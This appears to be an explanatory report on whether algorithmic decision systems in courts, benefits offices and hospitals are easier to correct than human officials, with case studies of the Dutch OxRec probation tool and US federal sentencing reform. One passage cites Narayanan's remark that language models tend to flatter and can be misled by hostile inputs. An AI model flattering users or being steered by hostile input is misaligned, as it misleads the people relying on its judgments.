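# Are embedded AI decision systems easier to correct than the human institutions they replace?

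## What it means to correct a decision system

An embedded decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions as a routine part of an institution's work. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, benefits offices use it to work out who qualifies for help, and hospitals use it to choose patients for extra care. The software takes over part of a judgment that officials used to make alone, and it makes mistakes, as they do. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan gave the best-known answer to whether its mistakes are easier to correct than theirs. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), his newspaper column, argued that discrimination by a program is easier to discover and to repair than discrimination by people.

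He had worked on a study of each kind. Between July 2001 and May 2002 he and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent out about 5,000 fictitious résumés in answer to 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. They assigned the names at random, so that similar applicants differed in whether their names sounded white or Black. White-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview, Bertrand and Mullainathan found in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*

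Mullainathan wrote the other study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), with Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli. It examined a commercial program that American health systems use to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. The program used a patient's predicted costs to estimate how sick the patient would be. Because American society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, Black patients got lower scores than their health warranted. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

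Mullainathan's case rests partly on how much work each discovery took. For the résumé study, he and Bertrand had to invent applicants, set up phone numbers with voice mail, fax the applications and wait for employers to call back. The health-care study was a statistical analysis of existing records. In a talk earlier the same year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, he argued more fundamentally that nobody can trust a hiring manager's answer about what would have happened had Brendan's résumé carried the name Jamal, since the manager may lie or may not know. With a program, an auditor can change the input and run it again. A program also needs a written objective, so an auditor can read the instruction someone gave the health-care program to predict cost.

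The rest of his case is that bias is easier to correct in software than in people. The résumé study revealed discrimination on average but did not show that any particular employer was at fault, and training against implicit bias has a modest effect at best. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the maker of the health-care program worked with the researchers on a revision that cut the bias by 86% on one measure. It is also easier to spread a software repair than to change hiring managers' minds one at a time.

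Mullainathan said that algorithms could reduce discrimination given "proper regulation", but that the United States did not have it. He wanted a duty to store every input, including the data behind the program, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Even then, the deeper bias of society would remain. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), including Mullainathan, had already warned in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that the gains in transparency "do not happen automatically". In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) repeated the claim with the condition "when regulated well", then described an American criminal justice system that does not meet it. Vendors know more about their tools than the agencies that buy them, few tools are properly evaluated before use, and nothing stops a flawed one from spreading.

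The two studies are also less comparable than they look, because the résumé study covered a whole labor market with many employers, while the other examined a single product whose maker chose to cooperate. Mullainathan called such inside access very rare. A benefits office with one director might well be easier to reform than hiring managers at large, and a vendor that refused to open its program would leave auditors in much the same position as the résumé study did.

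Repairing a program can also leave the underlying decisions unchanged. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener after finding it biased against women. As Mullainathan understood the news reports, the tool had learned to predict what human recruiters would do with a résumé, so dropping it left the recruiters' own bias in place. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) looked back over a decade of publicized algorithmic injustices and found it surprisingly hard to name many that anyone had adequately remedied by treating them as discrimination. He counts Amazon's withdrawal among the few cases with a somewhat happy ending. Where the program really was biased, companies and governments were generally willing to work on it once public scrutiny or a legal threat pushed them, which is a point in Mullainathan's favor. In many other cases, people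 had no explanation and no appeal. Dutch authorities used flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the scandal brought down the cabinet in 2021. Narayanan concludes that we should judge the whole institution, including the program, its staff and the people whose cases they decide. That seems right, and it means comparing two ways of running an office, each with its own habits of noticing and admitting mistakes.

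### The steps of correction

In this report, correctability means how quickly, completely and cheaply people can find a decision system's errors, stop them and remedy them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes a similar definition from David Collingridge, who wrote on the control of technology around 1980. For Collingridge, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only minor damage, which they can undo quickly and cheaply.

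Croy objects that correctability costs money. Monitoring takes staff, and nobody can spend a whole budget on catching errors. How much is worth spending depends on how frequent and serious the errors will be, which is hardest to know when a system is new. So the more correctable of two systems is not necessarily better. It may not be more accurate either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, covers work in which statistical predictions improved on judges' decisions, but also a comparison in which a common pretrial tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own.

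Correction has six steps and can stall at any of them:

- Detection: somebody able to report the error notices it. The time from the start of the error to this moment is the detection lag.
- Diagnosis: somebody works out the cause, such as the choice of cost as the thing to predict.
- Authority to change: somebody with the power to order a remedy does so. A hospital that understood the fault in the health-care program perfectly well could not rewrite the manufacturer's product, just as a benefits clerk cannot rewrite the statute.
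- Implementation: the change reaches actual decisions, through a new version at every site or new habits in every official.
- Redress: the institution repairs the harm already done, with refunds, quashed convictions or new hearings.
- Exit: the institution gets rid of a system that is not worth repairing.

Mullainathan's argument is strongest on detection and diagnosis, and it extends to implementation when the maker cooperates. It does not cover redress, and his column does not discuss the patients whom the old scores had already passed over.

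Success at one step of correction is little guarantee of success at the next. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit program that was very good at identifying biased decisions in a standard set of census records. Reversing every decision it flagged raised the ratio between the sexes' rates of favorable outcomes from 0.078 to 0.449, a large gain but still well short of 0.80, the threshold commonly used in the United States.

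The steps of a correction need not come in order. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, a guide for engineers who run online services, Sachto (2022) points out that restoring the previous version often ends the harm to users long before anyone has fixed the cause. A court or benefits office can do the same only if it still has an older program or staff who remember how to decide without one.

### Three kinds of system

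How hard each step is depends on the type of software the institution uses. The simplest type, coded rules, applies written rules to each case without learning from data. For example, a benefits program might compare a household's income with a legal limit. If a programmer typed the wrong limit, every household with an income between the wrong limit and the right one gets the same wrong answer. But the program's results can be checked against the law, and a programmer can find and change the faulty line.

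A risk assessment tool is a statistical formula that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe different ways of building these tools. The Public Safety Assessment, common in American pretrial hearings, gets its weights from logistic regression, a standard method for turning several facts about a person into a probability. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, seems to rely heavily on its designers' judgment. A tool the two economists helped build for New York City used machine learning to find patterns in the data and presented the result as a weighted sum.

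Errors in such tools show up only across many cases. If a formula gives a defendant a 20% chance of missing court, it isn't wrong just because that defendant misses court, but it is wrong if 40% of the people with that score do. The cause may be a badly chosen target, as in the health-care program, or data that earlier decisions have distorted. For example, designers can know whether defendants returned for trial only if judges released them. Correcting the tool can then mean choosing another target, gathering new data and re-estimating the weights.

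General-purpose language models learn from huge quantities of text and can respond to questions on almost any subject. An institution usually rents one from a vendor, sends it the case file with some instructions, and gets back a summary, a draft or a recommendation. No line of code holds the rule that produced the answer, and there is no short list of weights to inspect. The institution can rewrite its instructions, but the model belongs to the vendor, who may replace it with a version that handles the same file differently.

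In August 2025, Narayanan wrote that hostile inputs could make the models go wrong, that the models could discuss a policy more fluently than they understood it, and that they tended to flatter. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his list of weaknesses is a poor guide to how often they now fail. The vendor's control over the model is a separate problem that better answers do not solve. He also suggested that such models could help with correction. A system that could explain a decision to the person concerned, correct a false record when shown proof, and pass unusual cases to an official would catch some errors that a score alone would miss.

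Most embedded systems advise an official, who then decides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that settings such as pretrial release and medical diagnosis still require a person to oversee the algorithm and make the final decision. By 2021, places with more than 66 million residents used the Public Safety Assessment, and judges there still ruled on release.

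The arrangement makes sense because the program draws on far more past cases than any judge has seen, while the judge can see things about the defendant that aren't in the data. Officials also have discretion to decide a case by their own judgment, and an unusual case can lead them to rethink what the policy means. A coded rule or trained formula keeps applying the same criteria until somebody reviews the result.

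Having an official make the final decision is a weak safeguard against errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Narayanan describes vendors who sell a tool by promising full automation and, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to always decide. Anyone correcting a mixed system has to address both the score and how officials use it.

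### A measure of uncorrected harm

A rough formula makes the steps comparable. Let *n* be the number of decisions a year and *e* the share that are wrong. If the errors continue at a steady rate until somebody removes their cause, the number of wrong decisions left standing is

*n* × *e* × (detection time + decision time + implementation time) × (1 − share repaired)

with the times in years. Decision time covers diagnosis and the wait for someone with authority to act. The last factor is redress.

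Reliability engineers at Google use a similar formula. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown estimates the yearly loss from a fault in an online service by adding the time to detect it to the time to repair it, then multiplying by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. Brown warns that the result is only as good as the estimates behind it, and aims for the right order of magnitude. The warning matters more for public institutions, because a wrongful refusal of benefits can look exactly like a rightful one, whereas users notice when a website is down. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a late payment counts as much as a month in jail.

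In an invented example, a program and an office of human officials each make 10,000 decisions a year and get 5% wrong, which is 500 errors a year. All the program's errors come from a single fault. Nobody finds it for four years, and removing it takes another half year, so the program makes 500 × 4.5 = 2,250 wrong decisions and then none. The office starts training its staff after one year, which reduces its errors to 250 in every year after that.

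| Time elapsed | Program, total errors | Office, total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 500 | 500 |
| 4 years | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| 4.5 years | 2,250 | 1,375 |
| 8 years | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 20 years | 2,250 | 5,250 |

The two totals are equal at the end of year eight. The office has the better total at five years, but the program's is much better by twenty. With the other numbers unchanged, the totals become equal after twice the detection lag, so this would happen at two years if someone found the fault after one, and at eighteen if it took nine. If an institution replaces its software every ten years and gets new faults each time, the program might never have the better total.

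Redress can make that point come sooner. Suppose the agency reopened its files when it removed the fault and corrected 40% of the 2,250 wrong decisions. That would leave 1,350, slightly fewer than the office's 1,375 at the same time. If the agency has stored the program's inputs, it can find the people harmed by the program more easily than those harmed by the office, because it can search for cases affected by a single known fault, while the office's mistakes are scattered across thousands of separate judgments.

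The example favors the program in one respect, by assuming that the repair removes every error. If the repair had removed only half the errors, the program would have kept making 250 a year, the same as the office, and without redress its total would have stayed 875 higher than the office's permanently.

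## Finding the error

An official's bad decision usually looks like any other, and the official may sincerely believe the reasons in the file. So researchers look for errors in human judgment by comparing decisions that should match. They can invent matching cases, use real cases assigned to officials at random, or give several officials the same file.

### Testing people

In their résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented applications to employers, but only about four for each advertisement, which was too few to show whether a particular employer discriminated. Suppose a hypothetical employer calls back 9% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6% of equally good applicants with Black-sounding names. A researcher would have to send about 1,200 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, and the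 employer would surely notice before receiving them all.

Nobody can test a court like this, because each case needs a real defendant. But many courts assign cases to judges at random, and researchers have used this to measure sentencing disparity among US federal judges. Over enough cases, each judge gets a similar mix of crimes and criminal records, so a lasting difference in average sentences has to come from the judges.

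Error is again hard to identify in a single official's decisions. In a hypothetical court where sentences average 40 months, with a standard deviation of 40 months, a judge's average over 100 cases will often land anywhere between 32 and 48 months, depending on which cases the judge happens to get. If the court has 40 judges who all think alike, about two will still fall outside that range. And a judge who really is harsher than the rest may be the one sentencing correctly, since the comparison only measures difference from colleagues.

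Statistical methods can give better evidence of error than a comparison of averages. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, look for unjustified disparities, such as hiring decisions that favor one group over similarly qualified members of another. A disparity can be unjustified even if nobody intended it or considered group membership. Their technique, risk-adjusted regression, first estimates how qualified or how risky each person is, then compares how the decision-maker treated people from different groups with the same estimate. It works on records of both human and machine decisions, so software has no special advantage in this kind of audit. It also describes a pattern across many decisions and can't settle whether a particular refusal was wrong.

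A noise audit, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped popularize, gives several officials the same file, so differences in their decisions can't come from differences in their cases. It can reveal disagreements that averages hide. If one judge would sentence three offenders to 12, 24 and 36 months, and another would sentence the same three to 36, 24 and 12, both judges average 24 months, but they disagree by two years on two of the three offenders.

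Noise audits need the cooperation of officials, who know that their answers won't send anyone to prison. When the officials disagree, the audit shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. An official who disagrees with the others can usually give respectable reasons. Giving the same official the same file again doesn't help much either, because people remember files and like to be consistent.

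### Questioning a program

Investigators can rerun a program with altered inputs as often as necessary, and it has no memory of earlier runs unless somebody gives it one. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2020) bases an argument about evidence on this. It argues that a program's designers have to be far more specific than officials usually are, and that investigators can probe what the designers specified.

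Kleinberg and colleagues add that this specificity exposes trade-offs between competing values. A parole board can go for years without deciding how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one crime. Designers who set the threshold between "medium" and "high" risk have made such a choice, whether or not they realized it, and others can dispute the number.

The four authors warn that the benefit still depends on changes to law and regulation. An outside investigator needs a right to run the program as the institution has installed it and to see the answers staff actually entered. To judge how the designers arrived at the formula, the investigator also needs access to their data and objective. A published formula is a poor substitute for the installed program, as the Dutch probation service found in 2025.

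### OxRec

The Netherlands has three probation organizations, which advise prosecutors and judges on how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend, and on conditions that might reduce the risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. Since 2018 they have used a risk assessment tool called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism). It is compulsory in every advisory report, and staff completed it a little over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. These figures, and most of what is known about the case, come from *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026).

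To use OxRec, a probation worker answers thirteen questions about a person, including age, sex, length of detention, income, neighborhood and drug misuse. The program adds up the weights assigned to the answers and converts the sum into the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, with separate figures for any offense and for violent offenses. *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, gives the cutoffs for each risk category. A two-year risk of any reoffending counts as low up to 29%, medium from 30% to 49%, and high from 50%. For violent offenses, medium starts at 10% and high at 30%. Both the percentage and the category go into the report that the judge reads.

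Researchers at the University of Oxford built the tool in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some time between 2001 and 2009. Before adopting it, the probation service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) covers 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 people on probation, all followed for two years. The original tool greatly overestimated how many of them would reoffend, so the developers kept the Swedish weights but scaled everybody's estimate down by a constant factor.

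Scaling corrects the average prediction but doesn't change how individuals are ranked. The usual measure of ranking is the chance that a person who reoffends has a higher score than a person who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For OxRec, it was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. One possible reason for the difference is that the two countries used different definitions for eleven of the thirteen questions. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant doing at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for children.

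The Dutch version also lacks two of the original questions. The probation service dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. The developers then gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. They did not re-estimate the formula without the question. The other missing question is about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch records had no data on it, so the program treats everyone as free of it, and a probation worker who knows that a client is psychotic cannot enter that. The inspectorate accepts such shortcuts for calculating the risk of a whole population, but they give the wrong answer for an individual. Because the weights were all estimated together, removing a question properly means re-estimating all of them.

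These were choices, and the developers had described them in print. When the inspectors read the source code, they also found three plain mistakes:

- The program used the formula for detained people on people who were not detained, and the other way round. Estimates for detained people came out too low and those for everybody else too high.
- It classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained.
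- Its weight for drug misuse, in the formula for any reoffending, was 0.512. The published value is 0.571.

The first two mistakes canceled out for people with short detentions. The program wrongly classed them as not detained, but because of the swap, it then gave them the formula for detained people, which was the right one. A programmer who corrected only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

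The effect of the drug weight takes a short calculation. OxRec uses Cox regression, a method in which each weight multiplies the rate at which people reoffend. If *S* is the share of people with a total weight of zero who have not reoffended after two years, then

risk = 1 − *S*<sup>exp(total weight)</sup>

Drug misuse multiplies the rate of reoffending by exp(0.571), or 1.77, with the published weight, and by exp(0.512), or 1.67, with the mistaken one, which is about 6% lower. A drug user with a true score of 50% would get 48%, and one with 30% would get 28.6%. (The Dutch scaling would change these figures slightly.) A difference of up to two points was trivial for most people, but in both examples it moves the person down a category, from high to medium or from medium to low. A training podcast for probation staff suggested that a worker who thought a client was medium risk, when the tool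 rated them low, could check whether the score was within a point or two of the limit.

### How many people it affected

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors created a data set with every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended, with the missing questions restored, and once as the probation service's program did.

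| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

When predicting any reoffending, the program underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated the risk, it did so by an average of 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. The errors were much smaller for violent reoffending because the formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike, so swapping them had less effect.

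The inspectors arrived at the 21% by counting each combination of answers once, however rare it is in life. About half of their simulated people must therefore have been women, and about half must have had a severe mental illness. In the Dutch validation, women made up only 6% of the released prisoners and 12% of the probationers. Two news reports misread the 21% as an error rate in real cases. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", and Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* reported that about a quarter of the advice had misjudged the risk.

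Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, objected to the inspectorate's account in an email quoted by NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He wrote that no more than 3% of comparable groups have a severe mental illness, so leaving it out can have little overall effect. In his own simulation of 100,000 people, predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. He blamed the faulty predictions on the local software, which the developers had no part in. He also rejected the charge that the tool relied on old Swedish data, since the developers had revised it for Dutch use.

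Fazel has a good point about the 3%, because the simulation has far too many people with psychosis and so probably exaggerates how often the tool put someone in too low a category. His 1% is less reassuring. It resembles the inspectorate's own result for violence, an average error of around one point, and the quoted email doesn't make clear which kind of reoffending he simulated. An average can also hide errors that cancel. In the inspectorate's figures for any reoffending, the typical estimate was off by five points, but subtracting the overestimates from the underestimates leaves a difference of only about two. As for the Swedish data, both sides are describing the same thing. The developers adjusted the general level to Dutch experience but kept the Swedish weights.

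The simulation may also understate how many clients were placed in too high a category. The swap raised the estimates of people who were not detained, so if they make up more of the real caseload than of the simulated combinations, the real share may be higher than 6.7%. Nobody has published a count based on real clients.

### Seven years unnoticed

OxRec should have been about the easiest program in government to check, because its formula and weights were in a scientific article anyone could read. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, a test of the tool in Tajikistan, mentions a free online calculator that takes less than ten minutes to complete. But the article described the developers' formula, and the mistakes were in the probation service's copy. To find them, somebody had to calculate one person's score from the article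 and compare it with the score in the report. A defense lawyer with all thirteen answers could have done that in an afternoon, though few lawyers would think to check the arithmetic.

The inspectors found that no single person or body in the probation service was responsible for the tools, that knowledge about them was scattered across the three organizations, and that there were too few software tests to catch a wrong formula. A test with one detained person and one non-detained person would have exposed the swap before the first real case, unless the detained person's detention was short.

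Revalidation, which means repeatedly checking a tool's predictions against what later happened, would have taken longer but could also have found the swap. Suppose 1,000 detained people have a true average risk of 45% and the program gives them 40%, while 1,000 others have a true average risk of 30% and get 35%. The average prediction for all 2,000 is 37.5%, which is correct, so the check would have to examine each group separately to find the five-point error. An error that large can't be chance in groups of that size. OxRec predicts two years ahead, so a check on its first full year of clients could have been ready around 2021. The probation service had no schedule for revalidation, whereas American law requires a yearly review of PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool.

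Probation workers saw the scores every day but were badly placed to doubt them. They saw a percentage and a category, not the weights behind them, and an estimate of 38% looks as plausible as one of 43%. They often never learned whether a client had reoffended. Their training also discouraged doubt, as the staff podcast told them to take OxRec seriously and compared their own unaided judgment to tossing a coin. They could depart from the score if they gave reasons, and their final judgment matched it in 78% of cases. In 2020 the minister told the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, that OxRec was meant to make probation workers look critically at their own assessments, but nobody had a similar tool for examining OxRec.

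Public criticism in those years concerned a different problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighborhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighborhoods. The probation service answered that the tool didn't ask about ethnicity and that the neighborhood score moved the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. Such evidence, which can be obtained by altering inputs, doesn't settle the matter, because small shifts can still fall mostly on one ethnic group. The inspectors also saw the small effect as a reason against using the score, because Dutch human rights guidance permits such a variable only if it substantially improves the predictions, and one with hardly any effect is unlikely to do so.

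Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organization, told Dutch television that her organization had taken the 2020 warning "very seriously", DutchNews.nl reported. She said there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to treat neighborhood and income as relevant. But according to the inspectors, the probation service did nothing in the next five years to measure or reduce possible discrimination. The delay had little to do with detection, because a critic had publicly raised the suspicion and the institution had decided he was wrong.

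The old worry about discrimination was one reason the inspectorate chose the probation service for its first investigation of algorithms, which ran from January to October 2025. The inspectors had access that Van Dijck lacked, including the source code, the design documents and the staff who maintained the system. This access, roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind, let the inspectors find mistakes that nobody had been looking for.

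The inspectors could also date the mistakes. Programmers normally keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change and its date. The inspectors compared the stored versions with the current code and the original design, and established that all three mistakes had been there since OxRec came into use in 2018. No such record exists for a judge who has slowly grown harsher toward drug users. The mistakes went unnoticed for about seven years, and if every year resembled 2023 and 2024, staff completed the tool some 300,000 times in that period.

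Reading a tool's code is not enough to show that it predicts well. The inspectors found no programming mistakes in three other tools, which the probation service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. However, the service had no evidence that anyone had tested two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on Dutch offenders, so those two may work as designed and still predict badly.

### From the warning to the pause

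In July 2025 the inspectorate told the boards of the three organizations its findings so far and pointed out the risks of using OxRec. The organizations stopped using the tool on February 12, 2026, the day the final report became public. At 44,000 uses a year, seven months is about 25,700 uses. If the simulated 21% applied to all of them, some 5,400 people got the wrong category for general reoffending after the boards knew of the problem.

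That estimate wrongly assumes that the faults stayed in place until the pause. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), State Secretary Rutte told parliament that the probation service had repaired the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025. If the repair came in mid-October, three months after a mid-July warning, the old error rate applies to about 11,000 uses, which gives about 2,300 wrong categories. The remaining 14,700 uses may also have been faulty. Rutte mentioned "some adjustments" without saying whether they included the drug weight or the six-month rule, and nobody has reported that the missing questions were restored. He also attributed the whole 21% to software mistakes, although the simulation had included the effect of the missing questions.

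The estimate also assumes that the simulated rate holds for real clients, which nobody has shown, so the 5,400 is a rough indication of scale rather than a count. Even at face value, it is small compared with the more than 60,000 wrong categories that the same 21% would imply for the preceding seven years.

Pausing OxRec took seven months. The inspectorate thought it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible, or to suspend the tool if repairs would take long, but the probation service had told it that a suspension would have very harmful operational consequences. Rutte's successor, Van Bruggen, gave a similar explanation for the delay in Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026), a set of written answers to a member of parliament. Van Bruggen wrote that dropping OxRec changed the daily work of many people, who needed new working arrangements first.

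 Since the pause, probation workers have relied on their structured questionnaire and their own judgment, with a colleague checking the result.

No one has re-examined the earlier advice. Rutte and Van Bruggen both argued that re-examining it was impossible, because the advice always rested on human judgment and nobody can reconstruct what a probation worker would have thought with a different score. When another member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier sentence because of an algorithm's estimate, Van Bruggen answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie*, 2026). That answer carries little weight because nobody has checked. Westerik could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, though she thought it very unlikely.

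The argument from human judgment holds for the advice but not for the scores. The inspectors noted that the probation service could have retrained the tool on the data collected since 2018. If those records still contain each client's answers, a programmer could run them through the correct formula and list everyone whose category changes. Severe mental illness would still be missing, since nobody could enter it, but the recalculation would show how the swap and the drug weight affected each person. Lawyers could then review the files in which the score seemed to matter. The inspectors had already found 97 published court rulings that refer to OxRec. All of them refer to its estimate of general reoffending, where the errors were largest.

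The government wants OxRec back in use once the probation service has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software and a study of whether the neighborhood and income questions discriminate. The tool's latest confirmed status is "in development", with a new Dutch validation under way, according to its Algorithm Register entry, last changed on February 16, 2026. Van Bruggen told parliament to expect a progress report in the autumn of 2026.

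## Correcting judges: the record of United States sentencing reform

Finding the mistakes was the slow step in the OxRec case, but disagreement among American judges about punishment was never hidden. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) traces the statistical comparison of judges with similar caseloads back to 1933. It quotes an attorney general who complained in 1940 that sentences depended largely on which judge got the case, but Congress did not act until 1984.

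Before then, a federal trial judge could choose almost any sentence up to the maximum in the statute, and appeal courts hardly ever reviewed the choice. A parole board later decided how much of the sentence the prisoner would serve. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, published *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, in which he called these powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claimed to live by the rule of law. He gave the example of men who evaded the draft, some of whom got the maximum while others got almost no time in prison, depending on the judge. Frankel objected to the disagreement itself, regardless of which judges were right.

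He also helped organize a noise audit of fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In one case, the judges' sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. But the organizers had not told the judges whether to allow for parole. Anderson and colleagues cite a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent disagreement to different assumptions about how long the offender would actually serve.

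Edward Kennedy, a liberal, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative, sponsored the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Liberals and conservatives both wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also thought judges were too lenient. The Act abolished parole for future offenses and created the United States Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, to write guidelines that judges would have to follow. The first Guidelines took effect on November 1, 1987.

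### A sentence from the grid

The Guidelines center on a table of 258 boxes, arranged in 43 rows and six columns. Each row is an offense level, a score for the seriousness of the crime. The score starts from a base figure and goes up or down for details such as the amount of money stolen. Each column is a criminal history category, from I for people with little or no record to VI for those with the longest records. Each box gives a range in months, and for all but short sentences the top of the range can be at most 25% above the bottom.

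*United States v. Moon Seals* (Tymkovich, 2026), an appeal court's opinion in a Colorado case, shows how a judge reads the table. Malachi Moon Seals admitted twelve offenses, six for threatening members of Congress and their relatives and six for sending the threats across state lines. His offense level was 20 and his criminal history category was I, so the table gave a range of 33 to 41 months.

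| Offense level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27–33 | 30–37 | 33–41 | 57–71 |
| 20 | 33–41 | 37–46 | 41–51 | 70–87 |
| 22 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 51–63 | 84–105 |

Two more offense levels, or a criminal record that put him in category III, would have raised his range to 41 to 51 months. Under the original rules, the judge would have had to sentence him within the range unless the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because he had helped to convict somebody else, or the judge explained on the record what made the case so unusual that the Commission had not adequately allowed for it. By the time of this case, the Guidelines were only advisory. The prosecution, the defense and the probation office all asked for probation, which the Guidelines did not allow at that level, and the judge agreed "with severe hesitation". Within days Moon Seals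 threatened a former federal official, and the court revoked his probation.

The grid made sentencing resemble a coded rule that people apply by hand, but it was slow to affect actual sentences. More than a hundred district courts struck down the Act at first, according to *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the system until January 1989. Anderson and colleagues report that judges used the Guidelines in 18% of sentences in 1988, 55% in 1989 and 70% in 1990. Resistance explains only part of the delay. The Guidelines also applied only to crimes committed after they took effect, and a crime can take years to come to court. Software would not have removed this second source of delay, because a program that calculated sentences would have had to run the old and new rules side by side for just as long.

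### What happened to the gap between judges

Anderson and colleagues obtained a special extract of federal court records that identified each judge by a code number. They kept only court offices that seemed to have assigned cases at random throughout the period and had at least two judges with full caseloads, which left 77,201 cases from 26 offices between 1981 and 1993. They estimated how much two typical judges in the same office would differ in sentence length, after allowing for differences due to chance. In 1986 and 1987 the gap was 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months on an average of 29. From 1988 to 1993 it was 11%, or 3.9 months on an average of 35.

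A fall of about a third within a few years is a good result for an attempt to change how several hundred independent judges think about punishment, but the Guidelines may not have caused all of it. In 1986 Congress had also set mandatory minimum sentences for most drug crimes, and the three authors suspect that these contributed substantially. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not come under the Guidelines. In a comparison that left out 1988 and followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the gap fell only from about 17% to 13%, too small a change to rule out chance.

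Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, also used the random assignment of cases to judges, but studied a later period, comparing 1984–85 with 1994–95. Two of the three worked for the Sentencing Commission. They measured how much of the variation in sentences depended on the judge after accounting for the city, the type of crime and the offender's record. In nine cities with at least three judges who served in both periods, the judge's share fell from 2.32% to 1.24%. In a wider group of 41 cities, it fell from 2.40% to 1.64%.

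Measured in months, the judge's effect was larger than those percentages suggest, and it changed little under the Guidelines. The effect in months is the square root of the judge's share of the variation, multiplied by the standard deviation of all sentences. The figures for the nine cities imply that this standard deviation rose from about 52 months to 68. The judge's effect was therefore 52 × √0.0232, or 7.9 months, before the Guidelines and 68 × √0.0124, or 7.6 months, under them. In the 41 cities it rose from 8.9 months to 9.7. Judges accounted for a smaller share of the variation because sentences varied more overall, as the worst crimes drew much longer terms.

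The improvement was also uneven. Hofer and colleagues found that the judge's share fell from 7.5% to 4.6% in drug cases but rose from 5.9% to 10.4% in immigration cases and from 15.8% to 18.9% in robberies. The share for the city where the court sat also rose, from 1.8% to 5.6%. But cases are not randomly assigned to cities, so some of that increase may come from changes in the crimes prosecuted in each city.

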